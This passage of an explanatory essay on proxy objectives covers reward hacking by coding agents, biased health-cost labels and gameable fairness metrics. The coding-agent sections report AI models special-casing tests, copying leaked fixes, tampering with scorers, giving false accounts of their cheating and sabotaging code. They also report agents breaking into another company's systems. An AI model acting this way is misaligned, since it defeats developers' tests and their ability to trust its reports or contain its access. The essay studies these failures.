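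*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). Both trained on the same proxy, and a more reliable reward model measured their true performance. The larger model gained less from training, but true performance peaked at about the same distance from the starting behaviour for both, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same. According to the paper, some other internal findings contradicted this result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length.

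Results from 2026 are mixed on whether larger models are more prone to reward hacking. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters reached the highest peak in quality but began to decline after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for a model half its size. The paper notes that this does not prove the extra capacity itself was harmful. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models exploited the reward less, though its 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9% with an improved reward. *SpecBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for coding agents, with smaller but still measurable gaps for stronger models.

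These results can be consistent with those of Pan and colleagues, because a more capable agent may be better both at the intended task and at exploiting the reward. Greater capability may raise the true reward if the task was harder than the exploit, but may lower it if weaker agents could already do the task but not the exploit. Neither model size nor general ability is therefore enough to predict whether a new agent will exploit a given reward.

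The kind of training may matter too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related language models to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from general ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence from one model family and does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between models.

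Later findings also differ on whether the change is sudden. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that exploitation emerged gradually during training, with timing that depended on the flaw in the judge. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold in model size on coding tasks. In those tasks, visible hacking appeared only in models that had also developed a measurable tendency to reason about what the evaluator would accept and how to exploit it. Developers could test for this tendency directly.

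## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

The most capable AI systems of 2026 still fail in the ways the early robots did. These failures are easiest to measure in *coding agents*, which are language models that can read and edit files, run commands and see the results. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning and often reward them for passing automated tests, which is a proxy for writing software that works.

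### How tests become a reward

A test is a short program that runs software on a chosen input and checks the output. Many training tasks come from the histories of real software projects, where someone reported a bug and someone else fixed it. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, describes how these tasks are graded. The agent receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. When it finishes, the grading program installs hidden tests, overwriting any changes the agent made to those test files. Some of the tests failed before the fix and should now pass, and the others passed before and should still pass. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that developers treat a passing set of tests as the reward for solving the task.

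Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years, and the tests check 2000, 2023 and 2024. A correct function passes, but so does one that treats every fourth year as a leap year, which is wrong for 2100, and one that only stores the three answers. All three earn the same reward. A test for 2100 would catch the second function, but if the agent can see that test, it can add a fourth answer to the stored answers.

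Storing the answers is an example of *special-casing*, or fitting the code to the tests instead of the problem. An agent can also change the tests or interfere with the program that compares its output with the right answer. Like the robot hand in front of the camera, this changes the measurement and leaves the task undone. Hiding the tests makes special-casing harder, but the agent may still find the answer elsewhere. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that found the published fix for a bug and based their own on it. The resulting code may work, but the reward is still misspecified because the developers wanted to train a model that could work out the repair itself.

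### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Checking whether an agent passed honestly usually requires reading its code closely. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this by using tasks that no honest solution could pass. It took programming problems from LiveCodeBench and bugs in real projects from SWE-bench, two existing benchmarks, and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. The "one-off" version made one expected answer wrong, while the "conflicting" version had tests that required two different answers to the same question. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions when the tests contradicted them and not to modify the tests, so any pass counted as cheating.

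OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, a strict prompt with instructions to stop and explain if a test was faulty reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33% of them with the same prompt. Prompt wording made less difference on SWE-bench.

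Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. Letting agents end an attempt by asking for a human also reduced cheating. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell much less. Much of the cheating by OpenAI's models therefore seems to have happened because they had no other way to finish. These rates come from tasks that agents could not pass honestly, whereas ordinary tasks usually can be completed honestly.

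*SpecBench* uses 30 tasks that an honest agent can complete, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agent sees tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check the features in combinations that the instructions already require. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones, especially in large projects. The 90th-percentile gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table.

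Most gaps are harder to interpret than that one. If a database can sort records and join tables but can't do both together, the agent may have exploited the tests or may simply have failed to build the whole system. This ambiguity could explain why weaker models had larger gaps on *SpecBench*, while Zhong and colleagues generally found that more capable models cheated more, as Pan and colleagues' traffic experiments might suggest. But there were exceptions on *ImpossibleBench*, where the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

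### Knowing what the user wanted

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave o3 a task that involved writing fast code. The model's solution interfered with the timing and returned an answer that the scoring program had already calculated. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the researchers then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted.

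METR contrasts this with the boat in CoastRunners, which had no general knowledge of racing and could not have known that people expected it to finish. A language model can often describe the intended task accurately, but it earns the same reward for passing a test whether or not it can. Training can therefore reinforce a shortcut that the model would condemn if asked. Clearer instructions may not help. METR ran o3 on one task with several different added instructions, 20 times each. When told not to cheat, o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, although METR thought the model could probably tell that the situation was contrived.

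Reward hacking was much rarer overall than these examples suggest. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on another set, perhaps because the model could see the entire scoring program there. METR notes that a model receives no reward for its score during an evaluation, so cheating there is evidence of habits learned in training.

Gui tested whether coding agents search for leaked answers by removing every route to the answer from their environment. Nearly every model tested still searched, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui concludes that the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible, but the experiment only examined finished models, so it could not show where the behaviour came from.

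Later models have not been as frank as o3. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested attempted to cheat and did not reliably report it when asked. The models often did not mention cheating in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The Decoder gives cheating rates for five models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each, ranging from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Ignorance of the user's intention may explain some of these cases, though it cannot explain o3's ten answers. A model may also fail to recognise a shortcut as forbidden, or give a false account of what it did.

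### When agents work in groups

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and warned that those agents were often unreliable.

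In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat, across 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of those who saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. An agent might reasonably take an accepted cheat as a sign of what the organisers want, so the results for rejected cheats are more informative. After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

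### What cheating does to measurements of ability

Cheating also makes a model's ability hard to measure. METR summarises ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

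| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four attempts are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. The 30% figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the four tasks honestly. The 70% figure gives it credit for work it did not do. If models cheat mostly on hard tasks, leaving those attempts out makes the remaining set easier than the original. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding them also left METR with no data on several of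 its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of its three estimates for that model a robust measurement.

The tests can also be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* rejected that benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the total. Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

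Some tests required details that the instructions did not mention, so they rejected solutions that worked. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions. Leading models had nevertheless raised their pass rate from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task. Weak tests could account for some of those passes, and copying for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after catching models copying fixes from project histories.

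Training tasks built in the same way could have the same fault, with worse consequences. If a test requires a detail that the task doesn't state, an agent that writes a correct repair may get no reward, while one that copies the published fix gets all of it. Training would then favour copying even over solving the task correctly.

Two comparisons from late 2026 show large differences in how often models cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In December, the security company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 25 scenarios, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% there, so a model's rate applies only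 to the tasks tested. The low scores suggest that capable models need not cheat often, provided that the tests caught most of the cheating.

### What else a model learns from shortcuts

Rewarding a language model for cheating on coding tasks may also lead it to misbehave in other settings. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic training tasks that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began attempting to sabotage code, cooperating with malicious users and sometimes pretending to share its developers' aims. Safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

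Three remedies helped: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With the last method, called *inoculation prompting*, the model still cheated, but the cheating did not lead to other misbehaviour. The experiment shows that cheating on realistic training tasks can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose tasks where the cheats would work. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the wider misbehaviour until something in the model's context triggers it.

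Training a model to follow good principles may not stop it from later learning to cheat. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for cheating on coding tasks. When they did the same to a model that hadn't been trained on the rules, its cheating rate on the *ImpossibleBench* version of LiveCodeBench rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the rules also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules during this training. They cheated less than the original model on written tasks that were unlike the coding tasks, but automated monitors detected a smaller share of their cheating on code.

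Developers could penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, but this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. METR therefore suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and repairing the scoring program. Xiaomi took a partly similar approach in *MiMo-V2.6*. After noticing a tendency to cheat in early experiments, its developers added training data about proper conduct, prepared the environments to prevent leaks, searched them for remaining exploits and audited the agents' behaviour throughout training.

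## Medical spending used as a measure of medical need

Unlike the boat in the lagoon and the coding agents, a system can behave as its designers planned and still do harm because of its proxy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Race was not one of its inputs, but because it ranked patients by predicted cost, it passed over Black patients who were sicker than some of the White patients it selected.

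### How the software chose patients

Many health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their primary care doctors. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to identify the patients who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

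In the health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the software automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who saw more information about them and decided whether the programme would help.

The software based each score on the previous year's insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It learned to predict the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The quantity a model learns to predict is called its *label*, and because training favors accurate predictions of the label, the choice of label determines the model's objective.

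Cost seemed a reasonable measure of medical need because sicker people need and receive more care on average. Insurance claims record what that care costs, whereas no single number measures health. The programme was also partly meant to save money. The rest of the industry used the same label, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

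### Sicker at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores, inputs and label, as well as the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. Outside researchers rarely get this much access to a commercial algorithm. The team could therefore compare the health of patients with the same score.

At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and other measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function.

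The researchers then simulated a cut-off without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. Black patients made up 46.5% of the selected group after the change, up from 17.7%. The higher figure is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve, because the simulation used patients' recorded health from the year that a real model would have to predict.

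Comparing selection rates or average spending by race would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of the group above the cut-off, so the software selected them at a higher rate than White patients. Their average spending was also higher, at $8,442 a year against $7,540. But they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2, and the higher selection rate did not fully reflect this. Forcing the two selection rates to be equal, known as statistical parity, would have removed some Black patients from the programme.

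### How an accurate prediction produced the gap

The disparity existed before anyone trained a model. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients. When the researchers matched patients on the specific conditions, the difference was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

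Insured patients can still face barriers to care, such as having no transport to the clinic or no one to look after their children during an appointment. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and distrust of the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients with Black doctors accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

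Suppose two patients each have the same four chronic conditions. Ann lives near a clinic and sees her specialists regularly, so her care costs $3,000 per condition, or $12,000 a year. Beth misses appointments because she cannot leave work, so her care costs $2,400 per condition, or $9,600 a year. If nothing changes, an accurate model will predict the same costs for next year. If patients get a nurse when their predicted costs are at least $12,000, Ann qualifies, but Beth would need a fifth condition to do so.

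The same arithmetic applies to whole groups. Let $H$ be the number of conditions and $k$ the yearly spending per condition. A perfect cost model gives the score $R = kH$, so a patient with score $R$ has

$$H = \frac{R}{k}$$

conditions. At any given score, patients in a group with a lower $k$ must be sicker. In this example, they have 3,000/2,400, or 1.25, times as many conditions. The real ratio at the cut-off was 4.8/3.8, or about 1.26.

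The model does not need Beth's race as an input. Her claims show few visits and low spending last year, and both help predict low spending next year. A White patient who faced the same barriers would also be scored too low. The error becomes a racial disparity because more Black patients face such barriers.

The software showed little racial bias when judged by cost, the measure its makers used. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A developer who checked only whether the predictions were accurate would have approved it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would also have passed conventional tests of validity, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use.

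### Why more data would not have fixed it

The fault is closest to what Pan and colleagues call an ontological error, because spending was used as a measure of illness. Unlike the robots and game players, this model had no actions to take and no loophole to exploit. It learned to predict next year's spending from this year's claims, as intended. Goodhart's law does not quite fit, because cost already understated one group's needs before training began.

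A better fit would therefore have left the gap in place. In the example of Ann and Beth, the model already makes no errors. More representative data would not have helped either. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Ramamurthy, 2019) found that care-management models inherited the same bias from a nationally representative survey of medical spending. Simple techniques for making predictions fairer reduced that bias considerably, so a new label is not the only possible remedy.

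Adding inputs to a model that predicts cost can make it worse at finding patients with high medical need, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. They trained two models to predict future cost, using artificial patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate the confidential ones. One model used 128 measures of current health. The other also used past spending and demographic information, including race, for 150 inputs in total. The researchers then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the next year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients.

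Past spending is an example of an extra input that can do this. If two patients are equally ill now, the one who spent more last year will probably spend more next year, but may be no more likely to get sicker. A cost model that uses past spending ranks that patient higher anyway. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Suppose a model's prediction depends linearly on an extra input and that, among patients who match on the other inputs, this input is correlated with the proxy. If, among those patients, the input is uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction, leaving it out reduces the average squared error on the true outcome.

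More inputs generally help when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise. The cost label failed because its errors were systematic. The designer often has no measurements of the true outcome and must use knowledge of the health system to judge whether an input belongs in the model.

Obermeyer and colleagues write in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that a model with a biased target will be biased "*regardless* of the input variables", as quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021). In the experiment by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, removing inputs reduced the harm, but both models still predicted cost.

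### What changed with the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models without race as an input, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. For each model, the table describes the patients left out of training who scored at or above the 97th percentile.

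| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. The researchers consider the three models similar in overall performance, but training on chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. It also raised the group's share of all active chronic conditions by about two-fifths. However, the group accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a health system that runs the programme to save money.

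Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and knew more about their patients, so they could have corrected the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. Human review therefore did little to correct the ranking, although eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected who enrolled.

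The researchers took their results to the software's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost and left the rest of the system unchanged. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to improve a later version. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* notes that the study did not name the product or its developer, so outsiders cannot easily check what happened next.

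### Is a count of illnesses any better?

Recorded chronic conditions are also a proxy for medical need. A condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor may look healthy. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) examined a model that predicted whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. Its scores understated the risk of diabetes for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

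This objection weakens the case that the new label fully solves the problem, but it strengthens the original finding. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker. If doctors missed more of their illnesses, the true gap in health at equal scores was wider than the records showed. The blood tests help because they do not depend on a doctor's judgement, though someone still has to order them. A plain count of conditions also gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure, so a designer who uses one has to decide whether that is acceptable.

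A deeper objection is that the programme should go to the patients it would help most, who may not be the sickest. Suppose that enrolling one patient would cut their chance of a hospital stay from 60% to 55%, and enrolling another would cut theirs from 30% to 15%. The first patient has the greater need, but enrolling the second would reduce the chance of a hospital stay by three times as much. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume the neediest patients benefit most because this turns a hard question about cause and effect into an ordinary prediction problem.

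Predicting benefit would require evidence of what happens to similar patients with and without the programme, ideally from a trial that assigned places at random. Ordinary records can mislead because a patient whom a nurse keeps out of hospital appears in them as someone who did not need hospital care. A model trained on those records may then give similar people lower scores. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on proxy labels, lists such intervention effects among the known problems of decision-support models, along with goals that the available label leaves out. The label experiments show which patients each model would select, but not how much healthier those patients would become.

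Obermeyer and colleagues report that care-management programmes mainly prevent sudden deteriorations and do not reduce spending overall. Avoidable cost is therefore a better target than total cost, even for a health system that cares only about money.

*Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) puts more of the blame on long-standing inequalities in the health system, which the algorithm encoded. A new label cannot give Beth transport or time off work, but it can direct a nurse to her, which the old label did not.

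### Checks and rules since 2019

Later work has turned the study's lesson into routine checks. The first question in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) is whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method called AEquity on the same three labels. It reports that 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, were enough to identify the least biased label. A developer could run such a test before building the full model, but only on labels that someone has already collected.

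Similar faults persist in the algorithms that states use to identify medically frail adults on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. According to *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* (2026), these algorithms miss most adults with functional disabilities, and the gaps are larger for Black, rural, and American Indian and Alaska Native enrollees. The proposed redesign accepts more diagnoses, draws on shared health records and drops the requirement for a doctor's certificate, which people with poor access to doctors may struggle to get.

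In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule prohibiting discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that this covers paper flowcharts as well as software. Health organisations had until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race or another protected characteristic. A hospital could fulfil this duty without examining a cost model that excludes race, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

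In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. An HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force. How actively HHS will enforce them is less certain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* cites changed priorities, a large reorganisation and the removal of online guidance.

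Another change affects proxies that discriminate without anyone intending it. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and HHS regulations had applied it to practices with a discriminatory effect or purpose. In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed liability for effects alone, known as disparate impact, from its own Title VI regulations. HHS (2026) did the same in July, and LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that the change took effect immediately, without a public comment period. The cost label had a discriminatory effect, but there is no sign that its makers intended it, so a complaint about a similar tool would now be harder to bring under those regulations.

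Hospitals may also receive less information about the tools they buy. A rule published in October 2026 changes the certification requirements for health software. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that it removes all the "source attribute" requirements, which made developers supply details of how a decision-support tool was built and tested. The rule, which takes effect on 28 December, also removes the risk-management requirements for predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers that customer contracts and nondiscrimination laws may still impose obligations. A hospital that wants to know whether its risk score predicts illness or spending may have to require that information in its contract.

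## Fairness rules that a classifier can satisfy without being fair

Choosing a better label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, can make predictions fairer. A designer can also require a *classifier*, a program that sorts people into categories such as "admit" and "reject", to treat groups equally by some measure. That measure is a proxy for fairness, so a classifier can satisfy it and still treat people unfairly.

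Designers add such requirements because training for accuracy alone can shut out a whole group. In a 2019 talk, the computer scientist Michael Kearns gave the example of a college that predicts applicants' success from their school grades and SAT scores. Applicants from a small minority group cannot afford test preparation or repeated attempts, so their SAT scores are lower, although a slightly larger share of them would succeed. The single cut-off line that makes the fewest mistakes overall fits the majority and rejects every qualified applicant from the minority. A separate line for each group would be fairer and more accurate, but Kearns notes that many laws forbid using race as an input.

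### Three ways to measure fairness

Let $G$ be a person's group. Let $Y$ be 1 if the person is qualified and 0 if not, and let $\hat Y$ be 1 if the classifier selects them. *Statistical parity* requires equal selection rates:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = A) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = B)$$

*Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison among qualified people only:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, G = A) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, G = B)$$

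The share of a group's qualified members that the classifier selects is its *recall* for that group.

*Calibration* applies to a program that gives each person a score $S$, an estimate of their probability of being qualified. Of the people who score 0.7, about 70% should turn out to be qualified, whichever group they belong to:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, G = B) = s$$

An auditor can check statistical parity knowing only who was selected and which group each person belongs to. The other two measures also require records of who was qualified, which may be biased or missing. A lender, for example, finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it rejected would have repaid. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, therefore considers parity suitable when the labels are untrustworthy, but warns that it is particularly easy to game.

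### Filling the places at random

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 job applicants, 50 of them qualified, and an employer has 20 places for each group. The employer picks 20 qualified people from A and draws 20 names at random from B. The employer hires 20% of each group, which satisfies statistical parity. But only about ten of the people hired from B are qualified. When the others do badly, the employer can use their results as a reason to avoid hiring from B.

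Statistical parity does not rule out deliberately choosing unqualified members of a group to justify later discrimination against that group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this a self-fulfilling prophecy in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They consider it senseless, but say that something similar apparently happens in recruitment. Auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, but the firm takes less care to invite the strongest ones.

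The same failure can happen without bad intentions. In another of the paper's examples, the most talented students in one group tend to study engineering, while the most talented students outside it tend to study finance. An organisation that knows only the second pattern may recruit finance students from both groups. It can select from both at equal rates and still miss the most talented students in the first group.

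The random draw violates equal opportunity, because recall is 20/50, or 0.4, for A and about 10/50, or 0.2, for B. The employer could fix this by hiring 20 qualified people from B, which would raise B's recall to 0.4 without adding places. But because the rule requires only equal recall, the employer could also satisfy it by replacing ten of the qualified people hired from A with ten unqualified people from A. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 0.2 and a recall of about 0.2, and about half the people hired from each would be qualified. Nobody in B would be better off, and the employer would have hired about 20 qualified people when it could have hired 40.

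### Levelling down

*Levelling down* means reducing inequality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common methods for making classifiers fair often do this. They imagine a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among White patients. Its developers first lower the threshold for calling a Black patient high-risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Eventually the false alarms become unacceptable, and a gap in recall remains. The developers can still close it by relabelling some White patients as low-risk, so that the program misses more of their cancers too.

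Software that enforces an equality rule may lower one group's rate as well as raise the other's, because the rule does not specify the level at which the groups should be equal. The software usually looks for the most accurate classifier whose rates match. Predictions are least certain in borderline cases, so changing those decisions reduces accuracy least. Closing a gap with the least loss of accuracy therefore means changing some borderline decisions in both groups. Raising only the lower rate would mean changing decisions based on more certain predictions.

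Mittelstadt and colleagues tested FairLearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on a standard dataset of adults' incomes. They ran the code from its introductory guide, changed slightly to let the model treat groups differently. In separate runs, they made the toolkit equalise selection rates, recall, and the share of unqualified people rejected. Each time, it raised the rate for one sex and lowered it for the other. A code sample from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit did the same. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on computer vision, where most fairness methods improved equal opportunity by reducing average recall for every group. Developers who report only the gap between groups hide such losses, since a gap of zero could mean a recall of 90% for both groups or 20% for both.

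A lower selection rate for men does not by itself prove levelling down, because it might be necessary to raise the rate for women. Mittelstadt and colleagues checked this by raising women's selection rate as far as the usual parity method had, without changing the decisions about men. The usual method therefore had not needed to lower the men's rate to achieve the same gains for women. However, their method selected more people in total, which an employer with a fixed number of places could not do.

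One proposal is to require a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates, so that a developer gains nothing by lowering any group's rate. However, for the same gap between groups, the classifier is usually less accurate. A minimum rate is also only a proxy for fairness. An employer could meet a minimum selection rate by drawing names at random, and a hospital could meet a minimum recall by labelling every patient high-risk.

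Some philosophers value equality for its own sake and would see something good in levelling down. A more practical reply is that equality is sometimes worth making some people worse off, and Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this in certain cases. A college that spends lavishly on men's sport may be unable to afford the same for women, and so have to cut the men's budget to treat both fairly. Levelling down can also be a form of protest. When opponents sued to stop same-sex marriages in Benton County, Oregon, the county temporarily stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled the law, hoping to hasten equal rights. By contrast, officials in Jackson, Mississippi, shut every public pool so that Black and White residents would not swim together, and the US Supreme Court allowed it.

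Neither justification fits the cancer program. Missing a White patient's cancer does not help doctors find a Black patient's, unless the hospital has too few scanners for both. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer might worsen a program's results for White patients to force its owner to improve it for Black patients. But a fairness toolkit that automatically lowers recall does not require the owner to improve the program, and the owner may not notice the change.

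### Fair to each group but not to their combinations

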